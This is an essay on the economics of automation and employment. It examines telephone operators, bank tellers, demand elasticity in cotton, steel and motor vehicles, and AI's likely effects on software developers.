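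AT&T started late partly because switching was tied to the rest of its business. Operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings. Telephone numbers had to change too, because city callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. No one could dial the exchange name until AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial.

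In the study's model, a company saves money by automating a task but loses money when linked tasks use different methods. If that loss exceeds the saving, automating switching alone is unprofitable, even if the equipment is free. AT&T had to change the surrounding work too. In cities that converted, the number of female operators fell by more than a third, while telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

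Early automatic switches, which AT&T tested from 1902, also needed more than a decade of development before they could match operators on speed and accuracy. Bell managers valued personal service too and, as Price notes, disliked making customers do the work of dialing.

The slow finish to the conversion had more to do with the size of towns. Dial saved the most where manual switching was most complicated, so AT&T began with big cities. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, but only 7 percent of those outside the top 500 did. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas. Small exchanges had to wait until the equipment improved or the town grew. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it converted to dial.

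The role of wages is less clear. Price thinks the jump in operators' pay during and after the First World War was probably the main reason AT&T turned to automation. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert sooner, which is evidence against local labor shortages as a cause. But a nationwide rise in wages would have affected every city, so comparing cities can't rule out wages as a cause.

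State-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia also took decades to automate. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and they closed their last manual ones in 1976 and 1991 respectively, so AT&T's monopoly alone does not explain the delay.

### Baker's forecast

In 1964, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker wrote in *Technology and Women's Work* that the decline in operators' relative importance might be nearing an end. Nearly all local calls were automatic or soon would be, but she predicted that "no machines will be devised" in the foreseeable future that could completely handle all the remaining kinds of calls. Her list, quoted by Conversable Economist, includes person-to-person calls (where the caller asks for a named individual), credit-card calls, emergency and information calls, conference calls and long-distance calls from coin telephones. An AT&T executive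 she quoted expected to need as many operators as before, "perhaps more", even with a dial on almost every telephone.

Baker may have been right for a few years, if the count of 420,000 operators in 1970 is comparable with earlier ones. But she based her judgment on the electromechanical switches of her time. In 1965, the Bell System installed its first permanent fully electronic switch, in Succasunna, New Jersey. Later electronic and computer systems could do far more than connect two lines.

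Baker also assumed that a machine would have to handle each of these calls the way an operator did. But several items on her list were just ways of placing or paying for a long-distance call. Once people could dial these calls themselves and pay for them on an ordinary bill, they had little reason to ask for an operator. Much of the work on her list disappeared without a machine taking it over.

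## Bank tellers

Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over the most common parts of a bank teller's job, handing out cash and accepting deposits, yet the number of American tellers kept growing for decades. Teller employment has since fallen by more than two fifths, so it too has followed an inverted U. Economists and bloggers often cite the earlier growth to argue that automation need not reduce employment, and Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, applies the example to AI.

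### Bessen's account

American banks installed their first ATMs in the 1970s and rapidly added more from the mid-1990s. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen argues that the machines preserved teller jobs by making branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent as banks competed for market share.

A 35 percent fall in tellers per branch and a 43 percent rise in urban branches together mean about 7 percent fewer urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number steady. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the national total nevertheless grew from 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

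The national total covers different years, as well as rural branches and credit unions. A bigger problem is that Bessen's figures of 20 and 13 per branch probably count all employees, including managers and loan officers. They match the figures for total staff per branch in a Federal Reserve study, *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008). A rough estimate of fewer than six tellers per office supports this reading, based on about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and, according to Goolik (2015), 99,500 banking offices in 2009. The number of tellers could therefore have risen while total branch staff fell, if banks cut other branch jobs faster.

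The 43 percent figure is also misleading because it covers only commercial banks and runs to 2006, two years later than the staffing figures. Many of the added branches had belonged to savings associations, lenders that specialize in home mortgages, before commercial banks took their place. When Hannan and Hanweck count both kinds of institution, urban branches grew by only 13 percent. Savings associations had smaller branches, so 13 percent can't simply replace 43 percent in the multiplication. But if commercial banks owned about two thirds of urban branches in 1988, total branch staff fell by roughly a sixth.

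### What else added branches

Hannan and Hanweck also studied why the number of branches grew, comparing changes in more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 with the national trend. In urban markets, a 10 percent increase in population was associated with 7 percent more branches, and a 10 percent increase in income per person with 6 percent more. When a state let banks open branches statewide, the number of branches rose by about 10 percent in urban markets and about 5 percent in rural ones. Banks also opened more branches in markets not dominated by a few large banks, where traffic was worse, and when they earned more interest on the deposits they collected.

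The study could not measure the effect of ATMs, because they spread across the whole country at about the same time and its comparison between places removes national trends. But its estimates show how much branch growth other causes could explain. Between 1988 and 2005, the population grew by 21 percent and total real income by 66 percent. By the study's urban estimates, those changes alone would have increased the number of branches by about 38 percent, almost three times the actual growth of 13 percent. Lower interest rates probably explain some of the gap. The calculation is rough, because it applies differences between places to the country as a whole, but it leaves no growth for ATMs to explain. ATMs may still have increased the number of branches, with mergers or online banking offsetting the increase.

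The timing also favors deregulation over ATMs. Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* reports that only 14 states permitted statewide branching in 1975, and all but three did by 1990. A federal law that took effect in 1997 then let banks open branches across the country. *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking*, a report by the FDIC (the federal agency that insures bank deposits), shows that the number of banking offices grew nearly twice as fast as the population between 1970 and 2014. But between 1988 and 2006 the number grew more slowly than the population, so most of the faster growth must have come before 1988, when there were still few ATMs.

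One finding does fit Bessen's account. Staff per branch fell unusually sharply in markets where the number of branches grew unusually fast. Hannan and Hanweck suggest that banks may have opened more branches because each needed fewer people, but also that new branches, such as those in supermarkets, may have been smaller.

Elastic demand for banking is a less likely explanation. *Tellers*, an entry in the 2008 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, reports that tellers were about a quarter of bank employees. Since wages are only part of a bank's costs, tellers' share of costs was well below a quarter, and cheaper banking alone would have added teller jobs only if the price elasticity of demand was well above 4. In Bessen's account, banks instead used the savings to compete on convenience. That could have created jobs without lower prices, but no one has measured how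 many.

### From handling cash to selling

Bessen's second reason is that tellers' remaining work became more valuable. Once machines handled more of the cash, banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, especially small businesses, and sell them profitable services, which bankers called "relationship banking". According to the 2008 handbook, banks trained tellers to spot customers who might want a loan or an investment product and refer them to sales staff. Many banks also trained tellers to do some of the work of customer service representatives.

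This is partial automation. The shift toward sales may have slowed the loss of teller jobs in each branch, though neither source estimates by how much. The shift did not make tellers well paid. In May 2025 the median teller earned $43,030 a year, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

### The rise and fall of teller jobs

The table combines counts of all teller jobs with a separate series for full-time tellers, which comes from FRED. The 1970 figure comes from *Automated Teller Machine*, by the University of Michigan's Ford School, and the 1985 and 2002 figures come from Econlife. The later counts of all jobs come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, including its latest edition of *Tellers*.

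| Year | All teller jobs | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | |
| 1985 | 500,000 | |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 279,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 | 308,000 |
| 2007 | | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | | 235,000 |
| 2019 | | 241,000 |
| 2021 | | 173,000 |
| 2023 | 341,000 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 | 183,000 |

Only about a quarter of tellers worked part time in 2006, too few to explain the gap between the columns. The full-time series comes from a household survey, which may classify some tellers differently, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

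Most of the growth in teller jobs before 2002 came before 1985, when there were only 60,000 ATMs. From 1985 to 2002, the number of ATMs grew almost sixfold and the number of tellers grew by 5 percent, while the population grew by about a fifth. The highest count of tellers was 608,000, in 2006. By 2025 the number had fallen by 44 percent, although it has barely changed since 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will fall another 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500.

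The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not foresee the decline. In 2008 it projected that teller jobs would grow by 13 percent, to 689,000 in 2016, because banks were opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and keeping them open longer. In the same handbook entry, it warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". Four years later the Bureau still expected growth of 1 percent between 2010 and 2020.

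### Oks's argument

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, accepts Bessen's account of the ATM but argues that it stops too early. ATMs did part of the teller's job, but customers still came into branches, so banks had other uses for tellers. Banking apps let customers deposit checks or move money from anywhere, which left them little reason to visit a branch and banks little reason to keep one open. Oks attributes the loss of teller jobs to the resulting branch closures.

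Oks points out that the number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. The general lesson he draws for AI is that workers lose their jobs when a new way of organizing the work makes their tasks unnecessary, and rarely when a machine takes over tasks within the existing way of working.

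He also disputes Vice President J. D. Vance's claim that the country has more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Vance is right if the counts for 1970 and 2025 are comparable, though the population has grown by about two thirds since 1970. Comparing only those two years leaves out that teller employment rose and then fell between them.

### Online banking, the 2008 crisis and mergers

Branch closures explain only part of the decline in tellers. Between 2010 and 2016, the number of full-time tellers fell by 29 percent. The number of banking offices fell by only about 8 percent between 2009 and 2016, when the FDIC counted 91,851, so most of the early job losses happened in branches that stayed open. Closures later accounted for a larger share of the losses. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report that the number of branches fell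 by roughly 20,000 from a peak of just over 90,000 in 2010. That is a drop of about 22 percent by 2023, while all teller jobs fell by 39 percent. On these figures, closures account for about half of the job losses and smaller staffs at the remaining branches account for the other half.

Thinner staffing fits Oks's account, because a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. But customers had been using tellers less since well before the iPhone. Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught* reports that monthly teller transactions at the average office fell from 11,700 in 1992 to 6,400 in 2013. Debit cards, direct deposit of wages and ATMs all contributed. Banking by computer also began in the 1990s but was slow to displace the teller. In the FDIC's 2013 household survey, visiting a teller was still the most common way to use an account. Two years later, 37 percent of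 households mainly banked online and 28 percent mainly used tellers, according to *Share of U.S. Households without a Bank Account Drops*. These dates fit digital banking in general better than the iPhone.

Oks rules out the 2008 financial crisis as the cause of the decline in teller jobs because full-time teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But the total number of teller jobs, including part-time ones, fell by 8 percent between 2006 and 2010, before mobile banking was widespread. The crisis could also have reduced employment later, by weakening banks or pushing them into mergers.

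Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, compare these explanations using records of American branches over 26 years. They measure a bank's use of technology by how often its annual reports mention it. Branches of banks near the top by this measure were 29 percent more likely to close than branches of banks near the bottom. Branches of banks with many bad loans were 30 percent more likely to close than branches of banks with few. Mergers had the largest effect where the two banks' networks overlapped, raising the chance of closure by 215 percent. Technology for processing information inside the bank was more closely associated with closures than technology for customers, which fits poorly with Oks's explanation. But these are correlations, and a bank may mention its app in its reports even if customers don't use it. Keil and Ongena also find that banks' financial weakness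 helps explain when branches closed but not why closures continued for so long, since banks did not become steadily weaker.

Evidence on customers supports Oks more strongly. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) compares branches of the same bank in different neighborhoods, so the bank's technology and finances cannot explain the differences. Banks closed more branches where residents were better educated and more likely to own stocks. These people take up digital banking sooner, visit branches less and move their money more readily when another bank pays more interest. Closures sped up around 2015 and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, with more than 4,000 in 2020. The number of full-time tellers fell by 23 percent between 2020 and 2021, the largest one-year drop in the series.

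Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, come closest to isolating the effect of mobile phones. They compare counties that got 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for much of today's phone banking, earlier with counties that got it later. Local prosperity could have brought both faster networks and changes in banking, so they also predict the spread of 3G from lightning strikes, which make networks costlier to maintain. Full coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4 percent, and by 4 percent at banks that relied less on branches. Oks would expect a decline, but this one is small next to the 12 percent fall in branches between 2009 and 2020. But a comparison of counties would miss some of the effect, because a bank that launches an app may close branches everywhere, including places where 3G arrived late.

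### When customers stop needing the branch

Demand for banking kept growing as branches closed. In the year to June 2016, deposits at insured banks rose by 5.8 percent while the number of offices fell by 1.5 percent, according to the FDIC. Satiation therefore doesn't explain the loss of teller jobs. Customers still wanted somewhere to keep their money, but fewer wanted to visit a branch. In the formula for employment, this is a negative demand shift (d) for branch services.

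Even if ATMs created teller jobs by making branches cheaper to run, those jobs lasted only as long as customers needed branches. A second technology can remove that need without doing any of a worker's remaining tasks. Studying how well ATMs handled cash would have given little warning of this. Moving into sales gave tellers limited protection because they sold to customers who came in for something else.

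Oks goes too far, though, when he suggests that automating tasks within an existing system rarely displaces workers. Dial switching eliminated most of a city's operator jobs even though people kept making telephone calls. Bank branches are still automating tasks too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers per branch to fall further because of ATMs that issue debit cards and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches.

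## What produced the historical peaks

Employment rose and later fell in all six cases, but for different reasons. In the table, the elasticities for cotton, steel and motor vehicles are Bessen's, and the one for farming comes from the grain calculation.

| | Cotton textiles | Steel | Motor vehicles | Agriculture | Telephone operators | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work automated | Part of weaving | Part of making and rolling steel | Part of assembly | Harvesting, later plowing, cotton picking and milking | Connecting local calls | Handing out cash, taking deposits |
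| Did buyers pay less? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but no suitable price series | Not relative to manufactured goods before 1918 | No, rates usually rose | No clear evidence |
| Price elasticity, early and late | 2.13 and 0.02 | 3.49 and 0.16 | 6.77 and 0.15 | About 0.4 or less throughout | No estimate | No estimate |
| Demand shifts | Population, income, end of home weaving | Population, railroads, cities | Population, income | Population, exports | Growth of the network | Population, income, deregulation |
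| Imports or a replacement | Imported clothing, mainly after 1995 | Some imports, some aluminum | No estimate | Little | Calls that needed no operator | Online and mobile banking |
| Years from first automation to peak | About 105 (1814 to 1920) | About 95 (1856 to the early 1950s) | About 90 (1913 to around 2000) | About 60 (1850s to 1910) | About 30 (1919 to 1950) | About 35 (1970s to 2006) |
| Incumbent workers | In Britain, spinners lost their work and weavers their high pay | Unknown | Unknown | Many stayed on farms with too little to do, and many sharecroppers left | Those over 25 were less likely to have any job | Unknown |

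Elasticity of demand explains the peak in steel employment best and the peaks in cotton and motor vehicles only in part. Steel prices followed productivity for about a century, and Bessen's curve implies that demand became inelastic around 1930, only about two decades before employment peaked. Demand for cotton and motor vehicles was probably elastic early on, but it became inelastic about sixty years before employment peaked in cotton and forty years before it peaked in motor vehicles. Population growth kept employment up during those decades.

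Elastic demand explains little of the other three peaks. Farm jobs grew with the population, although demand for food was inelastic the whole time. Telephone companies didn't cut their rates, and tellers made up too small a share of banks' costs for cheaper banking to have created many teller jobs.

### How reliable the elasticities are

The close fit of Bessen's demand curves is limited evidence that rising productivity increased consumption per person. Both rose for most of the period, so the curves would fit closely whether or not one caused the other.

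Bessen was concerned that booms in demand might have distorted his productivity figures, so he replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler demand curve and compared the two sets of predictions. Their correlation was 0.97 for cotton and 0.99 for steel. Bessen reasonably takes this as a sign that any distortion is small, but it also means that anything that changed smoothly over time, such as income or the growth of cities, could have predicted consumption about as well as productivity did. For motor vehicles the correlation was only 0.75, mainly because the calendar misses the jump in productivity between 1910 and 1920. This gives little support for a closer link between vehicle sales and productivity, because 1910 is among the weakest observations in the data.

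The early elasticities also depend on which curve is fitted. The simpler curve, a quadratic in logarithms, implies an early elasticity of about 1.4 for cotton (2.13 with the lognormal curve), about 3.7 for steel (3.49) and about 2.6 for motor vehicles (6.77). Steel hardly changes, which is another reason to trust it more than the other two. With the quadratic, demand for cotton becomes inelastic about twenty years earlier. However, the quadratic's elasticities for cotton and steel end up slightly below zero, which would mean that people bought less cloth when it got cheaper. The lognormal curve cannot produce negative elasticities, and it fits better. With both curves, elasticity starts above 1 and falls a long way.

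Even that conclusion combines the effects of price and income, because Bessen's main estimates relate consumption to productivity alone, and higher productivity can reach buyers as lower prices or higher wages. He also fitted a version that lets income and price have different effects. For cotton, its best estimate is that demand responds about equally to the two, but the 95 percent margin of error runs from no response to income to one more than twice as strong as the response to price. For steel, the margin runs from about 0.3 to 1.2 times the response to price. Bessen concludes from these results that he can leave the extra income term out, but they are equally compatible with a large role for income.

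In his 2019 chapter, Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and in the working paper he says he wants accurate predictions, not unbiased coefficients. That is a fair defense of his employment curves, which track actual employment for long periods, but it is weaker for forecasts about AI. Forecasting whether cheaper software or legal advice will create jobs requires knowing how buyers respond to price, and a curve that predicts cotton employment well for the wrong reason doesn't show that.

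Writers on AI have nonetheless kept using the argument. The *Financial Times* discussed the 2019 article, according to Boston University's *Will AI bring a “jobpocalypse”?* (2026). *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, lists the response of consumer demand as one of three things that determine whether technology creates or destroys jobs, along with the extent of automation and the appearance of new tasks. Using the argument this way requires only the general mechanism, not Bessen's numbers.

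### Industries that never grew large

Cotton, steel and motor vehicles are well known partly because they came to employ so many people. An industry with inelastic demand from the start would have cut jobs as soon as it automated, and few people would study it today. These three cases can therefore show that employment can grow while an industry automates, but not how often it does.

Bessen answers that the inverted U appears to be general in manufacturing, in both rich and developing countries, and he cites work by Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski and by Dani Rodrik. He also ran a test on 227 American industries that he did not pick for their size. In six years between 1984 and 2003, a government survey asked people whether they used a computer at work. Bessen compared the share who did in each industry with the growth of hours worked there through 2007. He assumed that demand was already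 closer to satiation in manufacturing than elsewhere, so he expected computers to have a more positive effect on employment outside manufacturing.

The main result fits. Average computer use was associated with hours growing about 1.3 percent a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3.5 percent a year slower within it. Adjusting for imports made little difference. But when Bessen compared each industry only with itself over time, computer use was associated with slower growth in both groups. In another version, he predicted computer use from how many of an industry's workers had sedentary jobs in the 1970s, to rule out the possibility that growing industries bought more computers. In that version, computers raised employment outside manufacturing and had no clear effect within it, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Bessen also didn't measure elasticity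 in these tests, so some other difference between manufacturing and other industries in those years could have produced the result.

### Rival explanations

In *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, Autor and Salomons list three reasons economists give for expecting work to survive automation: demand may be elastic, rising wealth may create new wants, and workers may move from advancing industries to lagging ones. Only elastic demand explains how an industry gains workers because its own product got cheaper, so the other two reasons don't by themselves explain the rise in cotton or steel jobs.

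William Baumol argued in 1967 that labor moves toward industries where productivity grows slowly, and Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides later developed the idea. Suppose that there are two goods, that labor is the only input and that both industries pay the same wage. If buyers substitute between the goods with a constant elasticity σ, then

L₁/L₂ = constant × (A₁/A₂)^(σ − 1)

where L is employment and A is output per worker. If σ is 0.5 and productivity in manufacturing doubles relative to services, manufacturing employment falls by about 29 percent relative to services. The threshold is again 1, but this elasticity stays the same, so manufacturing cannot first gain workers and then lose them unless its productivity goes from growing more slowly than elsewhere to growing faster.

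Baumol's argument therefore predicts the fall in factory employment well but the earlier rise badly. With σ below 1, factories could have drawn workers from farms in the nineteenth century only if productivity had grown faster on farms than in factories. Bessen points out that it grew faster in factories. Output per hour grew by 3 percent a year in cotton and steel, and more slowly in grain.

Rising income is another possible explanation. The economist Colin Clark argued in 1940 that as people get richer they spend a smaller share of their income on clothing and housing, as Engel's law says they do on food. That explains why industries making necessities eventually lose workers relative to others, but it doesn't easily explain the early boom in cotton. Cloth consumption per person grew so much faster than income in the nineteenth century that income alone could explain it only with an income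 elasticity above 3, which would make cloth a luxury. Bessen objects that Clark's theory doesn't explain how a luxury became a necessity. He adds that from 1810 to 2011 real income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight-hundredfold. These are good arguments against income as the only cause, but it could still be one of several.

Buera and Kaboski combined unequal productivity growth and changing income effects in one model and compared it with long-run American data. The model still could not reproduce how steeply manufacturing declined in the later decades.

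Kiminori Matsuyama's 2002 model comes closest to Bessen's because it produces both the rise and the fall. In the model, households want goods in a fixed order. As incomes grow, more of them can afford a given good, so demand for it climbs. Once nearly everyone has it, they move on to the next. This would also explain why textiles peaked before steel and steel before cars. Bessen disputes this theory by pointing to the dates of the power loom and the assembly line, but those dates don't rule out a role for income.

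Poorer countries help distinguish the two explanations. If income alone determined when people had enough of a good, manufacturing employment should peak at about the same income everywhere. Rodrik finds that countries that industrialized recently peaked sooner and at lower incomes than the early industrializers, a pattern he calls premature deindustrialization. Productivity and prices could explain this, since a country that builds its first mills with modern machines needs far fewer workers to clothe its people. But trade could also explain it, because new factories in poor countries must compete with established exporters. Bessen himself suggests that imports may have slowed industrial growth in exposed economies.

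Trade can explain rising employment where an industry exports, as American wheat growers did after 1860, and falling employment where imports take over. It explains most of the textile jobs lost after 1995, but much less of the earlier decline. The think tank AEI notes that manufacturing's share of employment has fallen throughout the rich world for seventy years, so the fall began decades before the surge in Chinese exports. Trade among rich countries would have moved factory jobs from one to another, and could hardly have reduced manufacturing's share of employment in all of them at once.

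### Two centuries of patents and occupations

The broadest evidence on technology and jobs comes from *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), in which Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues study nearly every American occupation instead of a few famous industries. They compared the text of patents from 1836 onward with descriptions of what workers did. No official task descriptions exist before 1939, so they had a language model with web search list about fourteen tasks for each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two texts were more similar than 95 percent of all such pairs.

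For each occupation they then calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how unevenly that exposure was spread. The second measure matters because a worker can shift time to the tasks a machine doesn't do. An automatic telephone exchange covered most of an operator's job, whereas software that fills in expense reports frees an economist for research. They estimated

employment growth = β × average exposure + γ × concentration + controls

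for ten- and twenty-year periods. Inventors may aim at occupations where labor is scarce, which would confuse cause and effect, so the study also predicts exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology. The results barely change.

Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade, while those with exposure one standard deviation more concentrated grew by 6 to 7 points more. These effects are substantial but far from decisive, because the standard deviation of occupational growth over a decade was about 75 points. Technology accounts for about a third of the gap in growth between the most and least educated occupations from 1910 to 2020.

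Industries show the opposite pattern. Employment grew by 8 to 10 points more over the next decade in industries where the number of relevant patents grew one standard deviation faster. This fits the history of cotton, where mills expanded while hand weaving disappeared. The result held in both 1910–1970 and 1960–2020. If demand had been running out across the economy, the effect would probably have weakened in the later period, although new industries may have offset the aging of old ones. The gains could also have come from new products rather than falling prices, and the study cannot separate the two.

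The study doesn't settle what caused the inverted U, for two reasons. It compares occupations or industries within the same period, so it can't show whether technology raised or lowered employment overall. It also found no clear effect of exposure between 1880 and 1920, when employment in cotton and steel was growing. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the technology of those years may have complemented workers and that railroads enlarged markets, both of which would help explain the rise. They also note that the census often gave factory jobs different codes from the craft jobs they replaced, so the lack of a clear effect may be an artifact of the coding.

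In a comment published with the study, William Kerr worries that a language model may project today's knowledge onto the work of the past. He also notes that a task-based measure overlooks inventions outside the occupation. He thinks the inventions that matter most for a coal miner's future are in other sectors, such as solar power and battery storage, which can replace coal. Similarly, mobile banking helped reduce the need for bank tellers.

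The study's findings on incumbent workers are bleaker than the bootmaking evidence. Over twenty years, one standard deviation more exposure reduced an occupation's employment growth by 9 points among people initially aged 16 to 25, 15 points among those aged 26 to 45, and 35 points among those aged 46 to 65. So the slower growth did not come only from young people choosing other work. Kerr cites Swedish research that found workers whose occupations later shrank by a quarter or more earned about 5 percent less over the following decades than similar workers elsewhere. The lowest paid among them lost about 10 percent.

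Schmidt and colleagues also use their model to project the effects of AI. They assume that AI can fully do cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn and half do those that take one to five years, and that its price falls 14 percent a year, as the price of computers did. Over a decade, demand for highly educated occupations then falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated ones, a reversal of the twentieth-century pattern. With a different measure of AI exposure, the figure is 1.21 percent. The assumed limit on learning time already looks too cautious for the systems of late 2026. Kerr doubts the projection because AI is also making robots more capable, so manual jobs may not stay sheltered.

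### Conditions for automation to add jobs

The cases suggest five conditions under which automation adds jobs by making a product cheaper. Employment can also grow without these conditions if demand rises fast enough for reasons other than price, as it did for telephone operators, but only while that rise continues.

- Automation has to be partial. Cotton mills still needed weavers for every additional yard, while a dial exchange could connect more local calls without more operators. The thing to measure today is how many hours of human work an additional unit of output takes. If firms expand output for several years without adding hours in an occupation, automation of that work is nearly full, however many tasks people nominally keep.

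- Buyers have to pay less. In cotton and steel, prices relative to wages fell in step with productivity for generations, but AT&T raised its rates when it installed dial service. What customers actually pay for the same work, taken from contracts or invoices, would show whether savings are reaching them. Falling costs at the supplier would not.

- The workers' pay has to be a large part of the product's cost. By the late twentieth century labor was only about a fifth of the cost of steel, so even large savings on labor lowered the price little. An occupation's payroll divided by the full cost of what it helps produce gives the share.

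- Many wants for the product have to be unmet because of its price. Most Americans in 1810 owned very little cloth, and in 1910 few owned a car. The sign to look for is that total spending on the product rises when its price falls, in a comparison that holds the number of customers and their incomes steady. Rising sales are not enough, since sales were still growing briskly in cotton long after demand had become inelastic. New customers who could not afford the product before would be further evidence.

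- Nothing may replace the product itself. People went on wanting banking when they stopped wanting branches, and the tellers' remaining skills did not help them. The warning sign there was use per customer. Transactions with tellers had been falling for years before teller jobs did. For an occupation today, the equivalent would be customers who get the same result in a way that never involves its work, even while AI remains poor at the work.

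## Software developers

People use AI for software development more than for any other kind of work. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, reports that in early 2025 computer and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 percent of the American workforce but accounted for more than a third of requests to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Nearly all of those requests concerned programming. If AI creates or destroys jobs by making a product cheaper, developers should be among the first workers affected.

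### How many developers there are

Bessen reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Slashdot's *The Case Against an Imminent Software Developer Apocalypse* gives the 2022 number as just under 2.1 million, so the gain was 19 percent.

Later figures are less precise or cover wider groups of workers. Employers were still adding developers in June 2026, according to HRD's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it*. TechServe Alliance, a trade association for staffing firms, reports in *IT Employment Shows Little Movement as Technology Hiring Remains Selective* (2026) that total IT employment in August was only 0.28 percent higher than a year earlier. Any sizable recent growth in developer jobs has therefore come alongside losses in other IT work.

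Slok (2026) reports in *Factors Driving Job Losses in Software* that the software industry has meanwhile shrunk by about 200,000 jobs. This doesn't contradict Bessen, who counts workers in an occupation, whichever industry employs them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that most software engineers work for firms outside the software industry.

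Changing job titles are a bigger problem for the count, but they explain little of the growth between 1995 and 2025. Official statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who also design the product and take responsibility for it. According to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the United States had 500,000 programmers in 1995, and by 2025 it had 2.25 million developers and 250,000 programmers. The two groups together grew fivefold.

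They could explain much more of the growth since 2022. Crane and Soto track a broader group of 5.7 million "coders", which includes developers, programmers, database administrators and other occupations that need a lot of programming. This group grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1 percent a year afterward, a gain of roughly 190,000 jobs by the start of 2026. If developers gained 400,000 jobs, the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000.

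Programmers alone could account for that loss. Crane and Soto's figures imply about 455,000 programmers in 2022, roughly 200,000 more than DeLong's number for 2025. If all the missing programmers now do similar work as developers, half of the gain in developers is only a change of job title. Half is an upper limit, since some programmers surely retired or left the field. The estimate is also rough, because the numbers come from different sources and monthly counts are noisy.

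### Output, productivity and price

Bessen measures productivity as inflation-adjusted software output per developer. It grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. He calls the recent figures only suggestive, since they cover three years. Inflation-adjusted output grew faster than productivity, by about 9.3 percent a year, so the number of developers rose.

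DeLong doesn't say which years his figure of 9.3 percent annual output growth covers. Output growth is roughly the sum of productivity growth and employment growth, so the period can be checked against his other figures. From 2003 to 2025, output per developer rose by 150 percent, or 4.3 percent a year. If the 9.3 percent covers the same period, the number of developers should have grown by 4.8 percent a year. FRED lists 701,000 full-time developers in 2003, which together with DeLong's figure for 2025 implies growth of 5.4 percent a year. That is a little too high because the 2003 figure leaves out part-time developers.

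If the 9.3 percent covers only 2022 to 2025, the number of developers would have grown by 3.1 percent a year. DeLong's figure for 2025 implies growth of 2.3 percent a year since 2022, and Bessen's for February 2026 implies more than 5 percent, so either period is possible.

Neither gives the price elasticity of demand. In the notation used for the earlier industries,

output growth = a × f × s × ε + d

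where a is productivity growth, f is pass-through, s is labor's share of cost, ε is the price elasticity and d is the demand shift. If wages were the only cost, buyers received the whole saving and nothing else raised demand, Bessen's figures would imply an elasticity of 1.6 or 2.2, depending on the period. But an elasticity of 0.5 fits equally well if demand also grew by 6 or 7 percent a year for other reasons. In the first case better tools create developer jobs, and in the second they eliminate jobs that growing demand then replaces.

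Narayanan and Kapoor say demand for software is highly price elastic, citing the growth of programming employment from almost nothing in 1950 to millions of jobs while the amount of software grew a millionfold. Much of that growth came from the spread of computers, phones and the internet, so, like Bessen's evidence, it doesn't show how much demand responded to lower prices. The number of telephone operators also rose for decades because the network grew, although dial service didn't make calls cheaper.

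Better price data would help, but software prices are hard to measure because a price index has to compare products of the same quality, and this year's program usually does more than last year's. Bessen cites research by Byrne and Corrado and by Fleming that finds price declines comparable to those in his data, so software of a given quality has probably become cheaper. He does not estimate how much more of it people bought as a result.

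An error in the price index would also distort the implied elasticity. If the index overstates the fall in prices by 2 percentage points a year, correcting it would lower output growth from 9.3 to 7.3 percent and recent productivity growth from 6.0 to 4.0 percent. Employment growth would stay the same, but the simple ratio of output growth to productivity growth would rise from about 1.6 to 1.8.

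A large share of software developers write programs for their employer's own use. These programs have no sale price, but because the employer is also the customer, it receives any saving. For this work, the condition that buyers must pay less holds whenever AI lowers the cost of a finished program.

Software also differs from cloth in that making an extra copy of a program takes none of a developer's time, while weaving an extra yard of cloth takes some of a weaver's. A lower price that brings an app a million more users may therefore create no developer jobs. Developer employment depends on how much new and improved software is produced, which sales figures don't measure.

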